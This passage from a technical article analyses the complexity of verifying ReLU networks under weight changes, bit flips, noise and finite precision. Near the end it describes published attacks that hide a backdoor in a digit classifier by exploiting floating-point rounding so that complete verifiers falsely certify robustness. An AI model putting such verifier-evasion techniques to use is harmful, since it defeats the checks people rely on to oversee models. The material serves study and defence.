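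Only the weights w_a may change. Each can be 0 or 1, and all of them may change at the same time. A second output is always k − ½, and the required class is 2. The unit z_a passes its value to the four units that need it, so each w_a lies on a single connection and the construction uses no shared weights.

For the formula (a or b) and (not a or not b), which is true when exactly one variable is true, k is 2 and the second output is 1.5.

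| w_a | w_b | Value of (a or b) | Value of (not a or not b) | M | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the nominal network, both weights are 0 and the class is 2. Changing either weight alone changes the class to 1, but changing both gives class 2 again, so testing only the largest possible change would miss the failure.

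M exceeds k − ½ only if all k clauses are satisfied. Some admissible change therefore produces the wrong class exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether such a change exists is NP-hard even for one fixed input. The problem is also in NP, because the new weights serve as a certificate that can be checked with one evaluation of the network. One-input weight robustness, the complementary problem, is therefore coNP-complete when the number of changeable weights has no constant limit.

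### Intermediate values and unrestricted flips

Values between 0 and 1 don't help an attacker do better. By part (ii) of Wurm's lemma, the rounding bound mentioned earlier, M never exceeds the number of clauses satisfied after rounding values above ½ to 1 and all others to 0. If a clause is false after rounding, each of its literals already has the value 0 before rounding, so the clause contributes nothing to M. Every other clause contributes at most 1.

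For example, if w_a = 0.8 and w_b = 0.3, then t(a) is 0.6, t(not b) is 0.4, and the other two values are 0. The clause values are 0.6 and 0.4, so M is 1. Rounding the weights to 1 and 0 raises M to 2. Letting the weights take any value in [0, 1] therefore does not help the attacker, and the problem is exactly as hard as before.

The construction protects all parameters except the w_a, whereas the attacker of Zhang and colleagues can choose any m parameters. Spare copies remove this restriction too. Store each w_a as 0 with step size 1, let the v units z_a feed v + 1 copies of the clause-counting network, and require that at least one copy count no more than k − ½. The attacker may change m = v parameters by one flip each. (An unused weight of the right size in each layer sets the step size so that quantisation leaves the other parameters exact.)

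If the formula is satisfiable, the attacker flips the lowest bit of w_a for every true variable, and all copies count k. If it is not satisfiable, at least one copy remains undamaged. The attacker may have given this copy unintended inputs by altering earlier weights or biases, but Wurm's bound holds for all real numbers, so the copy still counts at most k − 1. The one-input problem is therefore also hard in the model of Zhang and colleagues, provided m can grow with the network.

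*Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) had already proved a related hardness result for one fixed input. In its example, a bank rejects a loan application and tells the applicant what to change. The bank may then retrain its classifier, shifting each parameter by up to δ, and the question is whether the changed application would still be approved.

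Their reduction is more complicated because every weight can change, including those that evaluate the formula. A weight of 0 or δ, followed by a weight of 1/δ, produces a 0 or a 1. Further units check that the result is exactly one of these. The rest of the network must still work when its own weights have small errors, and the proof shows that it does for δ below 2/25. Marzari and colleagues call the problem NP-complete, but their proof of membership in NP relies on guessing real-valued weights, so it has the same gap as Step 1 above. Guessing an activation pattern doesn't fix the gap here, because unknown weights in successive layers are multiplied together.

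### Two ways in which weight robustness contains input robustness

The first way is the special case with no weight changes, from which Zhang and colleagues obtain their hardness result.

The second way is to keep the input fixed and vary weights instead. Given any network and any box of inputs, we replace each input xᵢ with a weight wᵢ on a constant input of 1, and let wᵢ range over the interval that xᵢ had. (If the interval contains negative numbers, a bias shifts it above 0 before the ReLU, and the next layer shifts it back.) The new network keeps its classification of this one input under every admissible weight change exactly when the original network is robust in the box.

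The first two-unit network in this article gave the wrong class for the input (3, 0), which is inside the box of radius 1 around (2, 1). In the new version, the weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0 give the same outputs, 3 and 6, and the same wrong class. Checking one image against many small weight changes can therefore be as hard as checking a region of images with the weights fixed.

Converting a weight change into an input change is harder. *Efficient Adversarial Input Generation via Neural Net Patching* (2022) describes a method that first looks for a small change to the first-layer weights that alters the class. It then looks for an input that, with the original weights, gives the same first-layer values as the changed weights did. According to the paper, changes in deeper layers are not as easy to convert because the activation functions are non-linear.

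An equivalent input may not exist. In the 4-bit network, flipping one bit in the bias of y₂ produces class 2, which the nominal network never assigns in the unit square. For finitely many weight changes, weight robustness and input robustness are both coNP-complete, so the first can still be translated into the second in polynomial time. The translation has to construct a different network, because choosing a different input for the nominal one is not enough.

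## When do continuous weight changes make the problem harder than NP?

A certificate for a bit-flip violation can list the new weights, because each weight has finitely many possible values. When weights can take any value in an interval, some violations occur only at irrational values, which a certificate can't list as finite decimals. Wurm shows that finding a violation can then be ∃R-complete, which most researchers expect to be harder than NP-complete. The extra difficulty arises when a network uses the same uncertain weight in more than one place. If every connection has its own weight and the weights vary independently, finding a violation stays in NP.

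### Where the products come from

In the first two-unit network, fix the input at (2, 1). Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights into h₂, nominally 1 and −1, and let w₃ be the weight from h₂ to y₂, nominally 2. While h₂ is on,

y₂ = w₃(2w₁ + w₂) = 2w₁w₃ + w₂w₃.

If all three weights are uncertain, y₂ is quadratic in the unknowns. A path through d uncertain weights contributes a product of d unknowns, so a deep network can produce high-degree polynomials.

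These products of two unknowns do not arise if the input is fixed and all the changes are in one layer, because the values entering that layer and the weights after it are known. For a given activation pattern, each unit's total is then linear in the changed weights, so the pattern and the winning class again make a certificate that one linear program can check. This holds even for a convolutional layer that uses each weight at many positions. The 3SAT construction in the previous section changes weights only in the first layer, so this case is also NP-hard, and therefore NP-complete.

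Bit flips cause no products either, whether or not the network shares its weights, because the certificate names the flips.

### Wurm's theorem

Wurm's Theorem 6.4 concerns the question whether

∃θ ∈ W ∃x ∈ A: N_θ(x) ∈ B,

where W is the set of admissible parameters, N_θ is the network with parameters θ, and linear constraints describe the inputs A and the bad outputs B. The theorem says that this problem is ∃R-complete for networks of identity units, which pass their totals on unchanged. It remains ∃R-hard when all of the following hold:

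- W is a weight box.
- The network reads each stored weight on at most two connections.
- Every tolerance is at most P^(−c), where P is the number of parameters and c is any positive constant chosen in advance.
- B consists of linear equations between outputs.

The same is true with ReLU units. For c = 2 and 10,000 parameters, the third condition limits each tolerance to 10⁻⁸, so more precise hardware does not remove the worst case.

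The same question about identity networks with fixed weights is in P. Making the weights uncertain makes it ∃R-complete, without any on-off choices.

A certifier must decide the opposite question, whether the output is safe for every admissible change and every permitted input. Wurm proves that this problem is ∀R-complete for ReLU networks, where ∀R is to ∃R as coNP is to NP. The problem is ∀R-hard under the first three conditions, with a single strict linear inequality as the safety requirement. Wurm leaves open whether it is also ∀R-hard for identity networks.

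Membership in ∃R is the easier part of proving ∃R-completeness. *Beyond Bits* (2026) describes the class as a version of NP in which certificates can contain real numbers and the checker computes with them exactly. Here the certificate consists of the violating weights and input, and the checker evaluates the network.

New upper bounds on ∃R do not change the comparison with NP, because they do not supply short certificates. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) gives a proof that ∃R lies in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE built from questions about whether most candidates pass a test. ChatGPT wrote almost all of that proof, and OpenAI released a similar one about a week later.

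### How the reduction builds equations from weights

Wurm reduces from RANGE-ETR-INV, an ∃R-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether a set of constraints, each of the form a + b = c or a·b = 1, has a solution in which every unknown lies in its own given part of the interval [½, 2].

The network has one input, fixed at 1, and encodes the constraints as follows.

- **Variables.** For each unknown a, a weight p_a leads from the input to a unit v_a. The weight has the same interval as a, so v_a = p_a can take exactly the values allowed for a.
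- **Sums.** For a + b = c, the output condition includes v_a + v_b = v_c. This needs no new weight.
- **Inversions.** For a·b = 1, a new stored weight q has the interval of b, and the network reads it twice. One connection leads from v_a to a unit m, and the other from the input to a unit o, so m = q·v_a and o = q. The output condition includes o = v_b and m = 1. The first equation makes q equal to b, and the second then says that a·b = 1.

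All other connections have an exact weight of 1 and only carry values to the output layer.

An output condition can compare outputs but not weights, so the unit o turns the stored weight into an output. If the two connections had separate weights, the equation o = v_b would not constrain the weight that multiplies v_a.

Convolutional layers share weights in this way. If the constant 1 first passes through an extra unit, both uses of q fall in the same layer. That layer maps the pair (v_a, 1) to (q·v_a, q), so it is a convolution with a single weight, q, applied at two positions.

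The condition that every tolerance is below P^(−c), where P is the number of parameters, comes from RANGE-ETR-INV, which stays ∃R-complete when its intervals are very short. With k unknowns there are at most k³ + k² different constraints, so P grows no faster than k³. Wurm chooses intervals that shrink like k^(−(3c+1)), which is fast enough to meet the condition once k is large.

### A violation at irrational weights

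Take the two constraints a + a = c and a·c = 1, with both unknowns in [½, 2]. The network has three uncertain weights, p_a, p_c and q, and its outputs are

v_a = p_a, v_c = p_c, o = q, m = q·p_a.

The bad outputs are those with 2v_a = v_c, o = v_c and m = 1. These equations give q = 2p_a and therefore 2p_a² = 1. The only solution in the box is p_a = 1/√2 ≈ 0.7071 and p_c = q = √2 ≈ 1.4142.

Rational weights can nearly satisfy all three equations, but never exactly. With weights 0.7071, 1.4142 and 1.4142, the output m is about 0.99998 instead of 1.

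The digits of the exact weights cannot serve as a certificate, but in this instance "the positive solution of 2a² = 1" is a short, exact description. Larger instances can combine many such equations. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) states that solutions to ∃ℝ-complete problems often need irrational numbers of arbitrarily high algebraic degree, or doubly exponential precision. Nobody knows a kind of short description that works for all such solutions.

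For the safety version, Wurm combines the equations into one number. Since ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|, a ReLU network can compute

s = |2v_a − v_c| + |o − v_c| + |m − 1|,

and the network is safe exactly when s > 0 for all admissible weights.

This becomes a question about classification if the first output is always 0, the second is s, and the required class is 2. Ties go to the smaller position, so the class is 2 exactly when s > 0. This conversion is not in Wurm's paper.

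| p_a | p_c | q | s | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.8125 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.7071 | 1.4142 | 1.4142 | about 0.00002 | 2 |
| 1/√2 | √2 | √2 | 0 | 1 |

The same step works for every instance of the reduction. One-input weight robustness is therefore ∀R-complete for ReLU networks with shared weights.

### Violations by a clear margin stay in NP

In the last table, every choice of rational weights gives class 2. A computer that calculates exactly with rational numbers could therefore never show the failure, even though the network is mathematically not robust. This suggests requiring slightly more of the network than the right class.

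Suppose the required class's score must exceed every other class's score by at least ε, a positive number given with the instance, and the inputs range over a bounded box. If every weight and input changes by at most δ, the difference between the scores changes by at most K·δ, where K depends on the network and the bounds on its weights and inputs. K may be very large, but it has only polynomially many digits, because the network has polynomially many layers and each layer multiplies errors by a bounded factor.

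We can place a grid with spacing ε/(2K) over the weights and inputs. If the lead is at least ε at every grid point, it is at least ε/2 everywhere, so the network is robust. If the lead is below ε at some grid point, that point is a certificate with polynomially many digits. Deciding whether such a point exists is therefore in NP, with or without shared weights.

This argument, also not in Wurm's paper, limits the theorem's practical significance. A sound verifier can avoid ∃R-hardness if it is allowed to reject networks whose lead falls below ε under some admissible change. Assuming NP and ∃R differ, the cases that remain beyond NP are exact ties and leads too small to write down in polynomially many digits. NP-complete problems can also be infeasible.

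### Independent weights: the derivation

Wurm's first open problem concerns networks in which each weight is used on only one connection and has its own interval. Wurm remarks that such networks appear to express interval constraints rather than products. The derivation below confirms this and shows that deciding whether a violation exists is in NP. The complexity result is this article's own, but its main step already appears in research on interval networks.

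Consider a connection with weight w in [l, u] that leaves a node with value y ≥ 0. The product w·y can be any number from l·y to u·y. We can therefore drop w and introduce a variable p for the product, with

l·y ≤ p ≤ u·y.

Since l and u are known numbers, both inequalities are linear in y and p. If y is negative, they become u·y ≤ p ≤ l·y.

The certificate for a violation contains the activation pattern, one bit for the sign of each input, and the index of the class that wins. The checker then builds a linear program:

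1. It gives every connection a product variable p with the two inequalities above. Outputs of ReLU units are never negative, so only the inputs need sign bits.
2. It gives every bias a variable b that ranges over the bias's own interval.
3. It sets each unit's total to the sum of its incoming products and its bias, and adds the constraints from the activation pattern.
4. It maximises the lead of the guessed class over the required class g.

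Every real violation gives a solution of the linear program, with p = w·y on each connection. Any solution also corresponds to a real violation, because suitable weights can be recovered from it. On a connection where y is not 0, the weight w = p/y lies in [l, u]. Where y is 0, the inequalities force p to be 0, so any w in [l, u] works. The network with these weights computes exactly the values in the solution.

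The last step requires that each weight can be chosen independently of the others, which holds because each weight belongs to only one connection. A node's value can feed any number of connections, because the linear program uses a single variable for it.

A solvable linear program always has a rational solution of polynomial length, so the recovered weights p/y can be rational too.

Finding a violation is also NP-hard, because the 3SAT construction with one fixed input uses no shared weights and still works when its weights can take any value in [0, 1]. It is therefore NP-complete, and weight robustness for independent weights is coNP-complete. If only m of the parameters can change from their nominal values, the certificate also includes a list of those parameters.

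The certificate above also works for the problem studied by Marzari and colleagues, because its parameters vary independently too. Using this certificate instead of real-valued weights closes the gap in their proof, so their claim of NP-completeness holds.

### The derivation on the two-unit network

Let the six nonzero weights of the two-unit network each vary by up to 0.1, with the input at (2, 1). We guess that both hidden units are on and that class 2 wins. The products entering the hidden units satisfy

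1.8 ≤ p₁ ≤ 2.2, 0.9 ≤ p₂ ≤ 1.1, 1.8 ≤ p₃ ≤ 2.2, −1.1 ≤ p₄ ≤ −0.9,

with h₁ = p₁ + p₂ and h₂ = p₃ + p₄. The outputs satisfy

0.9h₁ ≤ y₁ ≤ 1.1h₁, 1.9h₂ ≤ y₂ ≤ 2.1h₂.

The largest value of y₂ − y₁ is 0.3, with h₁ = 2.7, h₂ = 1.3, y₁ = 2.43 and y₂ = 2.73. Dividing each product by its node value gives weights of 0.9 and 0.9 into h₁, 1.1 and −0.9 into h₂, 0.9 into y₁ and 2.1 into y₂. All six weights are admissible, and with them the network puts (2, 1) in class 2.

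With a tolerance of 0.05, the smallest possible y₁ is about 2.71 and the largest possible y₂ is about 2.36, so the class stays 1. Both bounds are exact, even though uncertain weights in consecutive layers multiply each other.

### What the interval-network literature already contains

In an interval network, each weight is an interval instead of a number. In *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020) note that making each weight a variable leads to non-linear constraints. They replace each variable with the two endpoints of its interval and obtain an exact MILP encoding for ReLU networks.

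Their proof relies on non-negative node values, so it does not cover negative inputs. For an input of −1 and a weight in [0, 1], their constraints would require the product p to satisfy 0 ≤ p ≤ −1, which is impossible, although p can actually be anything from −1 to 0. Bondalakunta and Prabhakar state this restriction in *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks*, where they note that an inequality with interval coefficients reduces to an ordinary linear one when the variables are non-negative.

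*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) handles negative inputs by splitting each input into a positive and a negative part. It also proves that every solution of its constraints corresponds to admissible weights. The proof uses the fact that a unit's total changes continuously as the weights move through their intervals, so it takes every value between its smallest and its largest.

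These papers present the encoding as input for a solver and do not use it to prove a complexity result. However, it implies that the problem is in NP, because deciding whether an MILP has a solution is in NP.

The idea is older than neural networks. Horáček, Hladík and Černý (2016), in *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity*, describe a theorem by Oettli and Prager about linear systems whose coefficients are intervals. Let A_c and b_c be the midpoints of the coefficients and right-hand sides, and Δ and δ their tolerances. A vector x solves at least one of the systems exactly when

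|A_c x − b_c| ≤ Δ|x| + δ.

This eliminates the unknown coefficients, just as the unknown weights were eliminated above. Horáček and colleagues use the theorem to show that deciding whether the intervals allow a singular matrix is in NP. Their certificate gives the signs of x, and a linear program then checks whether a nonzero x with those signs satisfies the theorem's condition. They warn that the singular matrix itself is a less convenient certificate, because using it would first require a proof that the intervals allow a singular matrix with few digits.

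A linear system with interval coefficients is also a one-layer identity network, in which the entries of x are the inputs and each coefficient is the weight of one connection. Deciding whether some choice of coefficients from the intervals gives a system with a solution is NP-hard, and *Testing weak optimality of a given solution in interval linear programming revisited* (2017) uses this problem to prove another one hard. With independent uncertain weights, the problem for identity networks is therefore also outside P, assuming P and NP differ, but it is still in NP. The certificate must include a sign for every node, because identity units can have negative outputs. If all the signs are known, a single linear program is enough.

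### Does the theorem rule out MILP encodings?

Wurm concludes that verifiers cannot handle weight faults by adding the weights as variables to an MILP, and that no reformulation gives an exact MILP encoding of polynomial size unless ∃R equals NP. The second claim follows from the theorem for shared weights, but it is wrong for independent weights, because the encodings by Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal and by Lechner and colleagues are exact and have polynomial size.

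Wurm's main example is analog hardware, where every weight has a small tolerance. The conclusion applies to such hardware only if it reuses a device for several connections or if the tolerances depend on each other. If each connection has its own device and each device varies independently, the MILP encoding is exact. The hardness proof also holds most weights fixed, including all those that only pass values on, so it does not by itself cover hardware in which every weight has a nonzero tolerance.

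Wurm points out that the theorem also holds for weights read only once if the admissible set can be any set defined by linear constraints. For example, the constraint q = q′ makes two separate weights act as one. An L₂ ball also links the weights, since changing one reduces how much the others can change. The derivation for independent weights therefore does not apply to an L₂ ball, but Wurm's theorem does not show that the problem is ∃R-hard in that case either.

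For shared weights, the linear constraints still give a sound but pessimistic approximation that treats each use as a separate weight. In the network for a + a = c and a·c = 1, restricting p_a to [0.5, 0.7] removes every violation, because 1/√2 is outside this interval. But with separate weights for the two uses of q, the solver can set p_a = 0.6 and p_c = 1.2, then use 1.2 for o and 1/0.6 for m. All three equations hold, although a single stored weight cannot have both values.

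### One shared weight

Wurm also leaves open the case in which only one parameter is uncertain. If the network uses that parameter on only one connection, the derivation for independent weights covers this case, with intervals of length zero for all other parameters. A fault in a convolutional layer is more complicated because the network uses the damaged weight w many times. The following argument, again not from Wurm's paper, shows that this case is also in NP.

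As before, the certificate specifies the activation pattern and the winning class. For any fixed w, the constraints on the input are linear. If the input region is a bounded n-dimensional box, the largest lead occurs at a corner of the set these constraints define, where n of the constraints hold with equality. The certificate also lists those n constraints. Solving them as equations gives each input coordinate as a quotient of two polynomials in w, with polynomially bounded degree.

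Substituting these quotients leaves polynomial inequalities in the single unknown w. Standard methods for locating the real roots of a polynomial can decide in polynomial time whether such inequalities have a common solution. The violating w may be irrational, but the certificate does not need to include it.

This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. It is NP-hard because it includes ordinary reachability, which is already NP-hard, as the case where the uncertain weight has no influence on the outputs. The argument for membership in NP extends to any constant number of shared weights, but not to all the weights of a network. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) notes that known algorithms for polynomial systems take time exponential in the number of variables. Wurm's reduction therefore uses a number of shared weights that grows with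 the instance.

### Why training is also ∃R-complete

Training also searches for weights, and its decision problem is whether some weights and biases bring the total error on a given data set down to a given threshold. Abrahamsen and colleagues prove that this problem is ∃R-complete, even with identity activation functions, one hidden layer, three outputs, data containing only zeros and ones, and a threshold of zero.

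Like Wurm's, their reduction starts from equations that express sums and inversions. They combine these equations into constraints such as x + 1/y − z = 0, then choose the connections and data points so that a network with zero error must satisfy these constraints.

Wurm concludes from the comparison that the hardness comes from the product of a parameter and a node value, not from the optimisation or the activation function. The product is necessary, but the case of independent weights shows that it is not sufficient. The same weight must also appear in several constraints. This happens automatically in training, because each data point adds its own constraints on the same set of weights.

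Abrahamsen and colleagues add cautions that also apply to Wurm's theorem. They chose the architecture to make the instances difficult, and their result assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real training uses 32-bit or even 8-bit numbers. They also do not know whether training remains as hard if an error slightly above the minimum is acceptable. *Why ReLU?* (2026) distinguishes ∃R-completeness results, which assume infinite precision, from NP-hardness results for training with numbers stored in bits.

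In the following table, "tied" means that linear constraints link the weights. The complexity class listed for identity networks with uncertain weights applies to general linear output conditions.

| Weights | Input | Units | Finding a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Region | Identity | P |
| Fixed | Region | ReLU | NP-complete |
| Bit flips, shared or not | Region | ReLU | NP-complete |
| Intervals in one layer only, shared or not | One point | ReLU | NP-complete |
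| Intervals, independent | Region | Identity or ReLU | NP-complete |
| Interval for one stored weight, shared or not | Region | ReLU | NP-complete |
| Intervals for many weights, shared or tied | One point or region | Identity or ReLU | ∃R-complete |
| Unrestricted, as in training | Data set | Identity or ReLU | ∃R-complete (finding weights that fit) |

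## Do random noise or finite-precision arithmetic make verification easier?

Some networks stay hard to verify under random noise, and finite precision removes only the difficulty beyond NP. The hardness proofs so far use carefully chosen weights and mostly assume exact arithmetic, so they might not have applied to trained networks, whose weights are partly random, or to real computers, which store only finitely many numbers. Finite precision also causes a new problem, because a correct proof about exact arithmetic can be false for the machine that runs the network.

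### Smoothed analysis

Smoothed analysis is a compromise between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary chooses an instance, random noise slightly changes every number in it, and the running time is averaged over the noise. An algorithm is fast in this sense if the average is polynomial whatever instance the adversary chooses. Spielman and Teng used it to explain why the simplex method for linear programs usually runs quickly in practice.

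Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, applies it to networks. The verifier must decide whether the output stays at or below a threshold for every input in a box. Before it starts, each parameter q changes to

clip(round(q + σZ)),

where Z is an independent standard normal variable and σ sets the noise level. Rounding to a multiple of 2^(−B), where B is the bit length of the longest number in the instance, gives the verifier finite numbers to work with. Clipping keeps them between −2 and 2. The box and the threshold do not change.

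The theorem is that if a sound and complete verifier had polynomial average running time for every base network, NP would be contained in BPP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every instance. Complexity theorists generally assume that NP is not contained in BPP, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP because BPP contains P. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, parameters between −1 and 1, and a noise level of σ = 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) that does not depend on the network's size.

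### Why the noise does not change the answer

As in the earlier reductions, the network counts satisfied clauses. But an unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that satisfies all clauses except one. The outputs that distinguish satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas then differ by a fixed amount, while the total effect of the noise can grow with the number of parameters.

Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem by Håstad. It is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment satisfies at most 90% of the clauses, even if every formula is of one kind or the other. For a clause whose literals have the values ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃, the network computes

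⅔[ReLU(ℓ₁ − ½) + ReLU(ℓ₂ − ½) + ReLU(ℓ₃ − ½)] − ReLU((ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3 − ⅓).

A clause with one true literal gives ⅓, a clause with three gives 1 − ⅔ = ⅓, and a clause with none gives 0. If all three values are ½, the result is −1/6. Soltanalian proves that rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the sum over all clauses, so the largest possible output is a third of the largest number of clauses an assignment can satisfy.

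With m clauses, this maximum is 20m/60 for a satisfiable formula and at most 18m/60 otherwise. A threshold of 19m/60 leaves a margin of m/60 on either side.

To bound the effect of the noise, Soltanalian gives each parameter an influence, a limit on how far the output can move per unit of change in that parameter. These add up to at most 23m. The average size of the noise is about 0.8σ, so the expected bound on the shift in the output is about 0.009m, compared with a margin of about 0.017m. Soltanalian then uses a concentration inequality, which limits how often a sum of many independent terms is far from its average, to show that the noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). For 1,000 clauses, this is below 10⁻⁵⁴.

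A verifier that was fast on average could now decide satisfiability. We build the network, add the noise and run the verifier for at most 100 times its average running time. The verifier runs out of time with probability at most 1%, and imperfect sampling of the noise adds at most another 1%, so the total error is far below 1/3.

A numerical experiment confirms that the margin has to grow with the network. Soltanalian combined up to 128 blocks of 32 ReLU units and measured the noise level at which the influence bound guaranteed the answer in half of the trials. The noise level stayed near 0.0011 when every block contributed to the margin, but when only one block contributed, it fell from 0.0012 for a single block to 0.0000085 for 128.

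The theorem concerns the worst-case base network, so it does not predict running times for trained networks. It also does not rule out fast algorithms for networks that have few inputs or that have large margins after training.

### Random changes and adversarial changes

In smoothed analysis, the verifier receives one network whose known weights already include the noise. Weight robustness requires the network to output the right class under every admissible change, however improbable. The network for a + a = c and a·c = 1 in the previous section fails only when its weights satisfy three equations exactly. It is therefore not robust, even though random real weights satisfy them with probability 0.

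Soltanalian's influence bound also implies a hardness result for weight robustness that is not in the paper. The bound holds for chosen changes as well as random ones. If an adversary may change every parameter by up to 2⁻¹¹, the output moves by at most 23m/2,048, or about 0.011m, which is less than the margin. It is therefore coNP-hard to decide whether the output stays below the threshold for all inputs and all such changes. Unlike the reductions in the previous section, which keep most parameters exact, this one gives every parameter the same nonzero tolerance.

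### Finite precision and the length of certificates

If a machine stores numbers in a fixed format, an input has a fixed number of bits, and a certificate can list them. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) uses this to show that reachability is NP-complete for networks whose parameters are already in a fixed-point or floating-point format. A fixed-point number has a set number of binary places, while a floating-point number has an exponent that moves the point.

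The complexity can rise when the instance contains a network with rational weights and, separately, the bit width of the arithmetic. Writing down the width 1,000,000 takes 20 bits, but writing down a number of that width takes a million. The way the instance describes the permitted inputs and outputs then also matters. Linear specifications consist of linear inequalities, while bit-vector specifications can refer to individual bits and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

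| Arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters already in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, width given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, width given separately, constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, all widths given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

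PSPACE, which limits memory but not time, contains NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger. NEXPTIME is the version of NP that allows exponentially long certificates and exponential time to check them. The exact complexity of the last case is unknown.

The PSPACE-hardness comes from earlier work by Henzinger and colleagues. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase in complexity over NP to the richer specifications, although some readers took the earlier work to show that quantisation itself causes it. For their upper bound, Alsmann and colleagues describe an automaton that reads the inputs and outputs one bit at a time, lowest bit first. It stores the carries, the rounding information and the activation pattern, but never all the bits of a number. Floating-point addition is harder to handle this way because it first shifts one number by the difference between the exponents. A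 constant exponent width limits the shift, but otherwise the automaton may have to store exponentially many bits.

Their proof for linear specifications has a gap when the width is given separately. It takes a short certificate from a theorem about exact linear programs, but rounding can create violations that exact arithmetic does not have. Consider

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x/2)

for x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic y is always 0. In fixed-point arithmetic with f binary places and rounding down, y is positive exactly when the last bit of x is 1. Writing out such an x takes f digits, exponentially more than it takes to write f. In this example "2^(−f)" is a short description of a suitable x, but the proof doesn't show that one always exists. For common formats of 8 to 64 bits the gap is harmless, because a full list of the bits is short.

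In a fixed format, every interval contains finitely many stored values, so a certificate can list the new weights, as with bit flips, and also the input. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore in NP, even with shared weights. The ∃R-hardness disappears, but the problem remains NP-hard because the 3SAT construction needs only a few simple constants and enough bits to count the clauses.

### How rounding produces false certificates

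*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of a rounding error. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10²⁰ + 2020 rounds to 10²⁰, so 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020.

They used this effect against MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory and relies on an MILP solver. One unit in their network added 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1. When the network ran, it added the 1 last and got 1, but the solver lost the 1 to rounding and treated the unit as always off. That unit controlled a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. The backdoor changed the predicted digit whenever the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images had a misclassified image nearby, the same as without the backdoor, but the true figure was 100%.

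Zombori and colleagues suggest defending against the backdoor by adding tiny random noise to the weights before verification. Noise of one part in a billion left the accuracy unchanged but stopped the two large numbers from cancelling exactly. This permanently disables the backdoor in about half of the cases. In a test case where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the images. Noise can therefore defeat an attack that depends on exact cancellation, but it does not make verification fast in general.

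A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can wrongly certify a network that runs in floating-point arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that uses exact rational arithmetic. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. These changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but they leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, a search found a misclassified image within the certified distance.

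The same search found no such failures in three normally trained networks. Their false certificates occurred only at distances of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter in practice. Jia and Rinard (2020) had earlier found false robustness claims by a complete verifier for a pre-trained network. The main danger therefore comes from networks built to deceive a verifier. Murray reports that Szász and colleagues went further by building backdoors that the execution environment triggers, for example through its order of summation or its precision.

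### Certificates about small weight changes

The three-equation network shows how a correct proof of weight robustness can fail on a real machine. If p_a ranges from 0.5 to 0.7071, and p_c and q from 0.5 to 2, the class is always 2 in exact arithmetic, because these ranges just exclude the violation at p_a = 1/√2 ≈ 0.70711.

Suppose the network runs in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic with p_a = 0.70703125 and p_c = q = 1.4140625, values that the format stores exactly. The product q·p_a is about 0.99979, which rounds to 1. All three equations then hold, s is 0 and the class changes to 1, so the machine misclassifies the input under an admissible change even though the proof is correct.

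Requiring a margin larger than the rounding error would prevent this. Another solution is to treat rounding as a further weight change. Murray gives the standard bound for multiplying a matrix W by a vector z of length n on a machine. Apart from a tiny error when products are extremely small, the result equals

(W + ΔW)z,

where ΔW changes each weight by at most a fraction (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 of its size. For 32-bit numbers u is 2⁻²⁴. The bound holds for any order of summation, provided that no number exceeds the range of the format. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, extend this idea to whole networks and show that the computed output is the exact output of a slightly changed network.

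A weight box can therefore cover rounding if we make it slightly larger. Let γ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, where the extra 1 accounts for adding the bias. To allow for a weight change of up to δ, the verifier uses the tolerance

δ + γ(|w| + δ).

For a weight of 0.5, a δ of 0.001 and 1,000 inputs to the unit, γ is about 0.00006 and the tolerance grows from 0.001 to 0.00103. The bias intervals need the same adjustment, plus a tiny amount to account for very small products. A sound proof for the larger box then covers the 32-bit network too.

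When a weight is shared, the verifier must apply the extra tolerance to each use separately, because the machine rounds each product separately. In the 16-bit example, the second use of q could then differ from the stored value by up to 0.049%. A difference of 0.021% is enough to make the product exactly 1, so a sound verifier would refuse the certificate.

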